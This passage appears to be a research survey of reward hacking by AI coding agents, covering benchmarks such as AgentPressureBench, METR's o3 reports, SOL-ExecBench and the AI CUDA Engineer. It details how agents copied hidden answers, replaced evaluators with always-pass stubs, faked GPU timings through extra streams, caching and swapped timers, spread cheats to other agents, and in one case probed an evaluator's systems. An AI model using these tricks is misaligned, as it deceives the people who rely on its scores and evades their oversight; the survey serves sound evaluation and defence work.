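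GPT-5.4 identified cheating by checking whether the code from suspicious rounds exploited the visible answers, rather than inferring it from the gap between the two scores. When four people checked a sample, its labels matched the majority on 92% of items, and most of its errors were missed cases. It found exploitation in 403 of 1,326 runs, on all 34 tasks and in 12 of the 13 models tested.

The most common methods were copying the answers into the predictions and training on the answers. GPT models mostly copied them, while Claude models mostly trained on them. In about 10% of the exploitative rounds, the agent used the answers to tune settings. This is much less serious, and tuning on visible cases is ordinary practice in AtCoder contests.

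In a preliminary experiment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 predicted people's income from census data, with 200 visible and 200 private examples. In all ten runs, accuracy reached 100% on the visible examples, but it averaged about 81% on the private ones.

In the main benchmark, the size of the gap between visible and private scores was a poor indicator of what the agent had done. Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the visible answers in a task on converting Russian text into its spoken form and ended with 1.00 on the visible test and 0.97 on the private one. Opus 4.6 did the same in a task on locating old Japanese characters and ended with 1.00 and 0.00. Only Sonnet's program fell back on a reasonable method when it had no answers to copy.

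Agents exploited the answers sooner under stronger pressure. By round 5, they had done so in 25% of runs with friendly encouragement, 75% with the standard, impatient prompts, and 42% with abusive prompts. Each figure comes from only 12 runs, so the difference between friendly and impatient prompts is suggestive, and the lower rate under abusive prompts may be due to chance. Pressure did not produce better programs, and private results in the published table were best under friendly prompts.

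The standard instructions did not prohibit using the answers, so some of these agents may have treated them as ordinary data. Adding a sentence that described the answers as part of a held-out test reduced exploitation from all 12 runs to nine. An explicit ban on using them for training, tuning or prediction reduced it to one. In the Russian task, Sonnet again proposed copying the answers, but dropped the idea after rereading the ban.

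### Agents selected on hidden scores

Another way to discourage false gains is to select the agents themselves by their hidden results. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, AIDE², also from Weco AI. One agent rewrites another's scaffold, and the rewritten agent then works on a set of optimisation tasks, guided by visible scores as usual. The system keeps the rewrite only if the agent's submitted programs score better on hidden data. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

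The researchers then tested the agents on kernels, which had played no part in the selection. As in the earlier study, the agents saw a kernel's speed in isolation, and the hidden test placed it in the training of a complete model. There were 38 combinations of kernel and model:

| Agent | Kernel reward hacking rate | Equivalent number of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| Best agent after about half the run | 39% | 15 |
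| Final agent | 32% | 12 |
| Agent developed by humans over two years | 39% | 15 |

The procedure rewarded agents whose programs scored well on hidden data, and did not directly reward a lower rate on kernels. About a quarter of the graded rewrites it rejected had better visible scores than the agent they would have replaced, so a system that chose by visible score would have accepted them. It is therefore plausible that agents selected on hidden scores developed a habit that carried over to kernels.

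The evidence for this is weak. The fall from 21 to 12 is about two standard errors if all 38 combinations are independent, and fewer are independent if the same kernel appears in several models. The fall also comes from only one sequence of rewrites. The final agent's average performance on ALE-Bench rose from 1,536 to 1,790, so it may have written more robust kernels because it was better in general.

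Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites lowered the rate. The final agent includes a reminder in every coding prompt that a private test will decide the score, which may well have helped. It also has a rule meant to avoid lucky high scores, but when the researchers replayed its runs, they found that the rule had never changed a choice.

In one rewrite, the agent modified the evaluation. A hidden scoring script crashed on all its cases whenever one failed, and the agent patched it so that the other cases would still count. Srikanth and colleagues describe this as a repair, and the script did have a fault. But the patch could also raise the agent's grade without improving its solutions, so a system that selects on hidden scores still has to deny the agent access to the scoring code.

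The rates from AIDE² aren't comparable with the 73.8% from the earlier kernel study. The agents in AIDE² used a different model and had 20 steps instead of 100. The definition of reward hacking also changed to include any kernel that crashed in training, or whose isolated speedup was above 1.02 but fell by more than half in training. A kernel can therefore make training faster and still count as reward hacking.

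### What a missing hidden gain can mean

The studies also differ in whether the hidden result has to get worse:

| Benchmark or system | What counts as reward hacking | What happened to the hidden result |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench and ALE-Bench runs | visible result improves, hidden result does not | fell, stayed level or failed; all counted together |
| SpecBench | any positive gap | usually rose, but less than the visible result |
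| AIDE² | less than half of the visible speedup survives, or a crash | may have improved, stayed level or fallen |
| AgentPressureBench | code exploits the visible answers | not part of the definition |

SpecBench's agents start with empty functions that pass few visible or hidden tests, so the database that reached 100% on visible tests and 35% on hidden ones was a large real improvement. The lookup-table compiler was a real loss, because the search replaced a program that passed 43% of the hidden tests with one that passed none. Both results count as reward hacking under the same formula.

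Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, separates these situations. The clearest warning sign is a visible score that rises while independently measured performance falls. A gap by itself may only mean that the two tests use different scales. If the visible test gives every program ten extra points, it still ranks them correctly, and choosing by it does no harm. Wahi therefore suggests subtracting the gap that existed before the optimisation began:

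growth in gap = (visible − hidden) at the end − (visible − hidden) at the start.

Wahi also warns against comparing gaps between unrelated benchmarks, because a point can mean very different things on each. The correction works well when the agent starts from a working program, as in most kernel tasks. It does little on SpecBench, where the starting gap is close to zero because nothing works yet. A finished program that nobody tuned on the visible tests, such as Claude's C Compiler, is a better reference there.

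Comparing weak and strong models helps distinguish lack of skill from cheating. On SpecBench, models with lower scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, had larger gaps between visible and hidden test scores, although they passed about as many visible tests as stronger models. Weaker models also produced more programs whose features worked separately but not together, as one would expect from agents that can write each part but cannot design the whole. Zhao and colleagues write that the database agent was not deliberately reward hacking, and they found deliberate exploits rare.

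AgentPressureBench shows the opposite pattern. Models that did better on the private tests exploited the visible answers more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. GPT-5.4 exploited them in 97% of its runs. Finding and using the answers takes some skill, and the weakest models rarely managed it or rarely tried. A team that switched to a stronger model might see fewer honest failures and more shortcuts, so the average gap between visible and hidden scores could grow or shrink.

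Testing on new seeds can rule out noise, and testing on a different kind of input can expose specialisation. Whether the agent broke a rule depends on its instructions and its code, so neither test can show this.

*EvilGenie* (2025) compared ways of detecting such violations on programming problems where agents could easily hard-code the test cases or edit the test files. A language model that read the agents' work was highly effective in clear cases, and adding hidden tests barely improved detection. However, a reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether a program scored well by luck.

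## When agents alter or bypass the scoring code

An agent that can change the scoring code can get any score without improving its program. AtCoder keeps its official scorer on its own server, but many benchmarks put the scorer, the reference answers and the agent's program on one machine, often in one folder. Agents have used this access to replace scorers, copy answers and edit benchmark scripts.

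### How the scorer comes within reach

Suppose an agent has to write a fast Python function. A simple scorer does the following:

1. It loads the agent's code.
2. It computes the correct answer with a slower reference function.
3. It starts a clock, calls the agent's function and stops the clock.
4. It compares the two answers.
5. It writes the score to a file.

If all five steps run in one process, meaning one running program with its own memory, the agent's code shares that memory with the scorer. Python lets code redefine most functions while a program runs, which programmers call *monkey-patching*. The agent's code can therefore replace the comparison or the clock as soon as the scorer loads that code. When called, the agent's function can also search memory for the correct answer and return it instead of computing it.

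Running the agent's code in a separate process closes these routes but doesn't protect the scorer's files. An agent that can write to the scorer's code can edit the comparison. If it can read the reference answers, it can copy them, and if it can write to the score file, it can enter a score without solving the task. In SWE-bench, for example, an agent can overwrite the test results.

In a heuristic contest, the agent often writes its own local scorer and may edit it freely. A bad edit misleads only the agent, and only until the official scorer rejects the program. Letting an agent edit the scorer does more damage when other people rely on the score, for example to compare models or choose a program.

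### How METR caught o3

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, is an early detailed record of agents altering or bypassing scoring code. METR tests how well AI agents carry out long software and research tasks. The report uses "reward hacking" for any way of cheating on a task, and most of its examples come from OpenAI's o3.

In one task that asked for a fast GPU kernel, o3 wrote a function that searched the call stack for the answer the scorer had already computed and returned it. The function also disabled a step that the scorer needed to measure the running time correctly. In another run, o3 returned an object that had the right shape and type but needed memory for only a single number. The object redefined equality so that every comparison with it came out true.

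A third task involved solving programming-contest problems. o3 replaced the evaluator with a stub that always reported success, and submitted a minimal program for every problem. The first stub failed because the scorer expected a different kind of function, so o3 corrected the stub and got a perfect score.

METR measured how often an earlier version of o3 did this on two collections of tasks. On HCAST, which consists largely of software tasks with a capped score, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, the rate was more than 43 times higher, or at least about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run.

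METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function there. This made the scorer easier to bypass and may also have given the model the idea of bypassing it. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with a different scaffold. Because the two task collections differ in several ways, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

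METR also searched for cheating differently on the two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, it looked for implausibly high scores. When it confirmed a hack, it read every run on that task and found many failed attempts to cheat. Scores can't be implausibly high on tasks where they are capped, so on HCAST METR had another model flag suspicious runs and then reviewed those by hand.

METR tried both methods on RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model. Both found the same two cases, the flagging model found two more, and the search for high scores found one more. If the methods miss cases independently, a standard estimate of the true total is

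(4 × 3) / 2 = 6,

where 4 and 3 are the numbers each method found and 2 is the overlap. The flagging model would then have missed about a third of the cases. These counts are tiny, but a detector would have to be far worse than that to produce a 43-fold difference.

Score-based tasks resemble RE-Bench more than HCAST when the agent can read the scorer and no score is the maximum. But even HCAST's lower rate would matter to an agent that writes programs in bulk. If each version tampers with the scorer with probability p, the chance that at least one of k versions does so is

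1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each version has a 0.7% chance of exploiting the scorer, the chance that at least one does is about 50% for 100 versions and 99.9% for 1,000. The real figures could be quite different, because the 0.7% rate from HCAST applies to whole runs and versions from one search resemble each other. But if a search keeps the best version, a single version with a faked perfect score would win every later comparison, and the search would build on it from then on.

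### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with shortcuts that the agent could find by exploring its files. The tasks involve processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding damaged datasets. The prompts don't mention cheating or monitoring. A grader outside the agent's sandbox recomputes the results, and a set of rules checks the agent's log for exploits, so a run with the right answer can still count as an exploit.

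| Model | All standard tasks | Speed tasks only | Harder variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 5.5% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 14.5% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 15.8% | 22.3% |

With this many runs, a measured rate of 0% could reflect a true rate of up to 1.3%. The harder variants have more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks, but offer the same shortcuts. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12 on the standard tasks. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, which supports METR's suggestion that difficulty contributes to cheating.

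Most of these exploits did not involve changing the scoring code. Thaman classifies 31% of them as skipping required steps, 24% as using leaked information and 19% as tampering. Tampering therefore occurred in about 1% of runs on average, although it was the most common type of exploit for o3.

In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a machine-learning model. It read the submission checker and saw that the checker never loaded the trained model, so it skipped the work and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file. The checker accepted the submission without any change to its code.

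Thaman illustrates tampering with an example reconstructed from patterns that recurred across runs, so its numbers don't come from a single real run. The task is to make a matrix multiplication program four times as fast. The agent cuts the number of timed repetitions from ten to two, adds a constant 50 milliseconds to the baseline and makes a superficial change to the program. The reported speedup is 5.1, and Thaman attributes 4.7 of that to the benchmark edits.

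The added constant alone could produce an effect of that size. If the original program takes 13.5 milliseconds, the altered benchmark records 63.5, and an unchanged program appears

63.5 / 13.5 = 4.7

times as fast. If the two factors multiply, the agent's own change made the program only about 9% faster.

Thaman also linked tasks into chains in which each step used the result of the one before. Exploit rates rose sharply once a chain included a fifth step. In all four task families, this is the first step that the grader checks against data or limits the agent can't access. Thaman suggests that agents are more likely to take shortcuts when they can't check their own work. If so, hidden tests would expose false gains but might also make agents more likely to fake them. But longer chains also involve more work, so the pattern doesn't establish that hidden checks caused the rise.

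### Tampering and leaked test data

Protecting the scorer doesn't stop an agent from using the test answers. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured tampering and leakage separately on three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Tampering meant changing how the evaluation script computed or reported the score. Leakage meant reading the held-out test data or answers during training.

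They first ran scripted attacks, which tried both methods in every run. They then let two small open models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, edit the code. They told the models to improve the score but did not tell them to cheat.

| What the setup protected | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded | Unscripted runs with a compromised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 50% |
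| Scoring only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data only | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Left to themselves, the models never tried to read the test data. This may not hold for stronger models or under pressure. In AgentPressureBench, many agents exploited visible answers when a simulated user kept demanding better scores.

The 50% rate may depend mostly on how Atinafu and Cohen set up their agents. The rate was exactly 50% for both models, and half of the runs used each of two agent designs, so one design may have edited the evaluation script nearly every time and the other almost never.

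A reported score can be wrong without tampering. In the control runs, the agents made no changes, yet the reported score differed from the reference score in 7 of 120 runs with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen. Atinafu and Cohen therefore counted a run as compromised only if they also found an altered script or a forbidden file access.

### Newer models

By 2026, cheating was common enough to disrupt measurement of a model's abilities. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

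METR normally reports a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities.

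The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating on hacking exercises in which a model must find a secret string in a simulated network. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time. Constantin (2026) gives the number of models as five in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked machines outside the exercise or probed the evaluation software for answers. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often.

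Claude Mythos Preview found other ways around a scorer in tests of AI research skills. According to the online digest *Reward Hacking*, the model moved the work on one task outside the timed part of the program. On a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on them.

The newest models appear to cheat less on some tests, but rates vary widely between tests. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker whose reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下* (何, 2026) gives a rate of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

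A different set of tests gave much higher rates for the two Claude models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found cheating in about 10% of runs with Fable 5.2 and about 30% with Opus 5.5. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes more than interference with scoring. In one of its scenarios, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

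### How training for reasoning affects cheating

The leading explanation is that models learn to exploit scorers during training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward, including exploiting a badly designed task. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from learning such unintended solutions.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four open models with versions of the same models that had been given additional reinforcement learning for reasoning. In all four pairs, the version with the additional training exploited flaws more often, by 32% to 170%. Averaged over the pairs, the rate roughly quadrupled on coding tasks and rose by 43% on other tasks. Much of the additional training used coding problems, which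 may explain the larger increase on coding tasks.

None of the eight test settings involved editing a scorer. In one, the model had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and submitted code that passed anyway counted as an exploit. In another, the model could invent a summary of a missing article. Part of the increase may also come from greater ability, because models without the extra training sometimes made too little progress on the more complicated tasks to exploit them.

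Thaman found that DeepSeek-V3, trained mainly on example answers, exploited flaws in 0.6% of runs, while R1-Zero, built on the same base model but trained directly by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%, about 23 times as often. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured a much smaller increase, 56%, from V3 to R1, a related model that had also learned from example answers. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much the additional examples reduced exploitation.

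More reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models in that comparison exploited flaws somewhat more often with high reasoning effort than with low, but the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. Each model had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to less exploitation. Extra reasoning could help a model find a loophole or lead it to reconsider using one.

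### Telling agents not to cheat

METR tried to stop o3 from exploiting the scorer by adding instructions to the prompt for a task that required a faster training script. The trained model's weights had to stay close to those of a reference model, so copying the reference weights was an obvious shortcut. METR tested four additions, with 20 runs each. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists whose research had real-world consequences, o3 still planned to exploit the scorer in 14 of 20 runs.

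A participant in a BlueDot course on AI safety later repeated a small part of this work. A language model judged the transcripts and marked all ten of o3's baseline runs as cheating. Forbidding o3 to copy the reference model did not help, but warning it that any cheating would lead to disqualification cut the number to three out of ten. o3 returned to cheating when the participant removed the warning and rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague. The judge had been only lightly tested, and ten runs per prompt allow only a rough comparison.

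When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models exactly which exploit to avoid, the average exploit rate fell for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. The rate fell almost to zero in a sales task where models could meet a quota by logging invalid sales, but it fell much less on the programming problems with a faulty test. People writing ordinary prompts usually can't name every possible exploit, so the effect will probably be smaller for them.

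Letting models give up on a task also had mixed results. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any data-entry task they could not solve, the exploit rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok, which exploited the task in 7% of runs. On the programming problems, the option to give up without submitting code usually helped less.

An explicit ban also nearly ended the use of visible answers in AgentPressureBench. Specific prohibitions therefore seem to work better than general appeals to honesty, although o3 violated one in the BlueDot replication.

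### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents also copy each other's shortcuts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test and a rule against writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault. Cheating meant fitting the code to the faulty test, which left the scorer unchanged.

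In the first experiment, which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. Other agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% then cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated.

A cheat can influence other agents by showing them a method that works or by suggesting that the method is allowed. Vaid's experiments support both explanations. An anonymous snippet of cheating code raised the number of cheats from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. In another experiment, Vaid showed single agents an empty record, so they saw no cheating method, and told them only that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. The number of agents that cheated rose from 4 to 30 of 68.

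Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. When a note said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the rejected code still cheated.

The effect was strongest within a single conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem moved on to a second with no teammates' code to read, and 70% of them cheated on it. The rate was 32% among agents that had seen no teammates' code on either problem, and 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

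Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, with one planted cheater in each and no labels on anyone's code. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents without one. On a second problem in these networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, the number of agents that cheated fell from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second warning reduced it to two. But when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

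Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see an accepted cheat.

A search like ALE-Agent's could spread cheating in a similar way, because it shows the language model the best program so far along with its score. An exploit that gets a high score would look like an accepted solution. Vaid's results with rejected cheats suggest that marking such a program as invalid may not stop the cheating from spreading if the code stays in the history.

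### Deliberate cheating or misread instructions?

Some of o3's behaviour is hard to explain as a misunderstanding or an accidental edit to the wrong file. For example, it repaired a fake evaluator after the first version failed. METR also asked o3 ten times whether its plan in one of these cases matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. This shows that o3 could recognise the problem when asked, but not that it had considered the user's intention while writing the code.

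peralice added a sentence to one prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, although the sentence did not say which solutions were allowed. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2's drop is some evidence that it had not simply misread the task, since a misreading would have given it little reason to change its approach. However, the added sentence may have made it more careful in general. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the result comes from one artificial task.

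Other cases are more ambiguous. On one METR task, models often used operations that the instructions had forbidden, but METR left the task out of its count because the models might have forgotten the rule. On another, o3 tried to read contest answers that it wrongly believed were on the machine, and METR counted the attempt as reward hacking.

Thaman's benchmark counts copying answers from a grader's metadata file as an exploit, even though the standard prompt doesn't forbid reading the file. An agent could reasonably assume that a file in its task folder is part of the task material. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut would save time. These justifications show that the model chose the method deliberately, but not whether it thought the method was forbidden.

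When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI accepts that some models may have misunderstood the rules, which is plausible in exercises that require hacking some machines and forbid hacking others. But AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway.

METR's human testers had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. The testers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally saw.

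Both explanations therefore have some support, and the balance varies by case. Adding a clear rule against the shortcut can help distinguish them. If the agent then stops using it, the original instructions may have been unclear, although the agent may also have known better and stopped only because of the rule. If an agent breaks a rule that names the exact shortcut, as o3 did in the BlueDot replication, a misunderstanding is much less likely.

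### What this means for live contests

All the tampering described here took place in benchmarks and safety tests, not in a live heuristic contest. The tampering rates can't be applied to AtCoder, because the agents could reach files or processes that a contestant can't. A contestant submits only source code, which AtCoder's server runs and scores, so editing the local scorer can't raise the official score.

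The submitted program still runs on the organiser's machine, so in principle it could exploit a weakness there. An agent could also use submissions to learn about the secret cases. For example, it could submit a program that returns a poor answer whenever a case has a certain property, then estimate how many cases have that property from the drop in the provisional score. GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions for a similar purpose in METR's tests. This information would be more useful in short contests than in long ones, because the system test in long contests uses new cases.

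Keeping the scorer on another machine doesn't stop an agent from trying to reach it. A configuration error made one of AISI's hacking exercises impossible to solve. The model working on it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

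## How programs are made to look faster than they are

In speed tasks the clock is part of the scorer, so an agent that can't make its program faster may still find a way to shorten the recorded time. Timing a GPU is difficult, and many of the known tricks exploit details that also cause honest mistakes.

### How a scorer times a kernel

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, describe a complete timing procedure. The benchmark comes from the chip maker NVIDIA and has 235 kernel problems drawn from 124 AI models. Each problem includes a *reference*, which is working PyTorch code that defines the right answer. The scorer proceeds as follows:

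1. It runs the reference and stores the outputs.
2. It runs the submitted kernel on several sets of random inputs and checks that the outputs agree with the reference within a tolerance.
3. It runs the kernel ten times without timing it. This is the *warm-up*, and it matters because first runs are often slow while the software compiles code and reserves memory.
4. It times 50 runs, then repeats the warm-up and timing twice more and averages the three trials.

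Before every timed run, the scorer overwrites 256 MB of GPU memory, which clears the GPU's cache, a small, fast memory where the previous run may have left useful data. The scorer also locks the GPU's clock speed, which would otherwise vary with heat and power, and never times two kernels on one GPU at once.

Most benchmarks report a speedup, which is the baseline's time divided by the kernel's. A slower baseline raises this number just as a faster kernel does. When PyTorch is the baseline, its speed depends on its settings, such as the acceleration setting that Zhang and colleagues switched on.

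Developers also train models on this ratio. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, gave an incorrect kernel a reward of zero and a correct one

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(speedup − 0.8)).

A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.55, one twice as fast scores 0.77, and one with a speedup of 100 scores almost 1. A false speedup of 100 would therefore influence the model's training more than a real speedup of 2, though the formula limits the difference. Tehrani and colleagues added code analysis and a language-model judge to catch false speedups.

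### Why a clock can stop before the work is finished

A GPU works *asynchronously*. The main processor puts a kernel in a queue, called a *stream*, and carries on without waiting for the result. Suppose adding a kernel to the queue takes 10 microseconds and running it takes 500. If a timer on the main processor stops when the call returns, it will show 10 microseconds, making the kernel seem 50 times faster than it is. A tester can easily make this mistake even when no one is cheating.

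The usual remedy is *synchronisation*, which makes the main processor wait for the GPU to finish before reading the clock. Another is to place markers in the stream before and after the kernel and have the GPU record the time when it reaches each one. SOL-ExecBench uses these markers, which are known as events in CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming platform.

Timing with events can also miss work, because each event covers only the stream that contains it and a GPU can run several streams at once. If a kernel sends its work to a second stream, the two events in the first have almost no work between them, so the measured time is too short. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists misplaced synchronisation and timing on the wrong stream among the ways generated kernels get artificially short times.

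### Three families of timing exploits

Lin and colleagues had a group of AI agents optimise every problem in SOL-ExecBench to obtain strong baselines. They rejected 589 of the agents' submissions, or 14.5%, as reward hacking, by which they mean gaming the evaluator instead of writing a faster kernel. They sort the exploits into three families.

Some submissions **hide work with concurrency** by running it where the timer doesn't measure, such as on a second stream or a background thread. The most intricate example used a *CUDA graph*, a recording of GPU operations that a program can replay with little overhead. While making the recording, the program computed the correct output, but on a stream that the recording didn't cover. The timed replays therefore did no work, and the output still held the correct numbers from the first pass.

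The scorer runs the same kernel many times, so a submission can compute the answer once, store it and return a copy during the timed runs. Some submissions recognised a repeated input by its address in memory. Others returned an object that did its computation only when the scorer compared it with the reference, after timing had ended.

**Changes to the measuring environment.** Some submissions replaced the function that reports elapsed time, much as o3 interfered with the timing step in METR's tests. Lin and colleagues also put lower numerical precision in this category, where a kernel that should work with 32-bit numbers calculates with 16-bit ones and converts the result back at the end.

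| Family | Exploit | Submissions | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrency | work on a second stream | 100 (2.5%) | ban on extra streams |
| Concurrency | work on a background thread | fewer | count of active threads |
| Caching | reuse of an earlier output | 67 (1.6%) | fresh copies of inputs at new addresses |
| Caching | no computation after the first check | fewer | several checks on random inputs |
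| Caching | computation delayed until the comparison | no figure | only ordinary, finished outputs accepted |
| Environment | replaced timing functions | 134 (3.3%) | check that these functions have not moved in memory |
| Environment | lower precision | 259 (6.4%) | tighter tolerances |

The largest category, lower-precision computation, is also the most debatable, because the kernel really does run faster and loses only accuracy. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision on problems where the result still meets a tight tolerance. Excluding this category and counting each submission only once lowers the rate from 14.5% to about 8%. Neither figure includes undetected exploits.

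Timing fraud is only one way to fake a speedup. Shetty and Jain (2025), who work on GSO, a benchmark that tests how well models speed up software libraries, had a language model vote several times on whether each solution was a hack of any kind. On average, it flagged 30% of a model's solutions. Flagged hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts, so the tests caught fewer than half of the hacks.

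The countermeasures also restrict honest programs, because the ban on extra streams applies even to kernels that use them legitimately. Lin and colleagues accept this because large kernels usually gain little from extra streams. *CANN Bench* (2026), a similar benchmark for Ascend chips, accepts such kernels but does not fully rank them until its software can observe the extra streams reliably. It also keeps the exact triggers of its defences secret.

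Some exploits are too well disguised for automatic checks, so a language model also reads every SOL-ExecBench submission before it runs. A few submissions had tried to evade such review by storing compiled machine code as text. A person reviews any kernel that might become a new baseline. In KernelBench-Verified, Zhang and colleagues corrected the baseline and added hidden tests, but an audit with two language models still led to six confirmed hacks that the tests had missed.

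### Times that the hardware rules out

A scorer can also catch a false time without knowing how the program produced it. Every computation needs a certain number of arithmetic operations and has to move a certain amount of data, and the chip has a top speed for each. The shortest possible time is

T_min = max(operations / operations per second, bytes / bytes per second).

One SOL-ExecBench problem requires moving about 126 MB of data. This takes about 16 microseconds at the chip's 8 terabytes per second, but the arithmetic takes about 60, so the shortest possible runtime is about 60 microseconds. If a kernel is timed at 20 microseconds, either it skipped work or the clock or the estimate is wrong.

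SOL-ExecBench builds this limit into its score. With T for the kernel's time and T_base for the baseline's,

score = (T_base − T_min) / ((T − T_min) + (T_base − T_min)).

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If a kernel appears to beat the limit, Lin and colleagues inspect both the kernel and the estimate of the limit. The estimate can be wrong because it uses only the size of the data, and a kernel may legitimately save work when the data contain many repeated values.

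The physical limit catches only exploits that report times below it. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a kernel with the agents' median score of 0.73 takes about 68. An exploit could report 55 microseconds, which would look excellent but still be physically possible.

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) therefore gives the limit to a language model that also reads the code. The paper reports that once an agent had gamed the test in one attempt, the exploit tended to carry over into later attempts, so an early check can prevent many wasted attempts.

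### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI published results that depended on a faulty check of this kind. Its system, the AI CUDA Engineer, translated PyTorch code into CUDA kernels and improved them by evolutionary search. In each round, several language models received up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness test, ordered from slowest to fastest, and proposed four new ones.

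Sakana AI announced speedups of 10 to 100 times for common PyTorch operations (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The project page for *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) listed speedups of 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another. The median speedup over all 250 KernelBench tasks was only 1.34 times. Sakana AI also released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified, partly so that others could train models on them.

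Outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm the speedups. With help from a Twitter user called main_horse, Sakana AI found that its system had discovered a "memory exploit" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes how an empty kernel can pass in this way:

1. The reference computes the right answer and leaves a copy in GPU memory.
2. The software releases that block of memory for reuse but doesn't erase it.
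3. The submitted kernel asks for space for its own output and receives the same block.
4. The kernel does nothing, and the scorer finds the right answer in the block.

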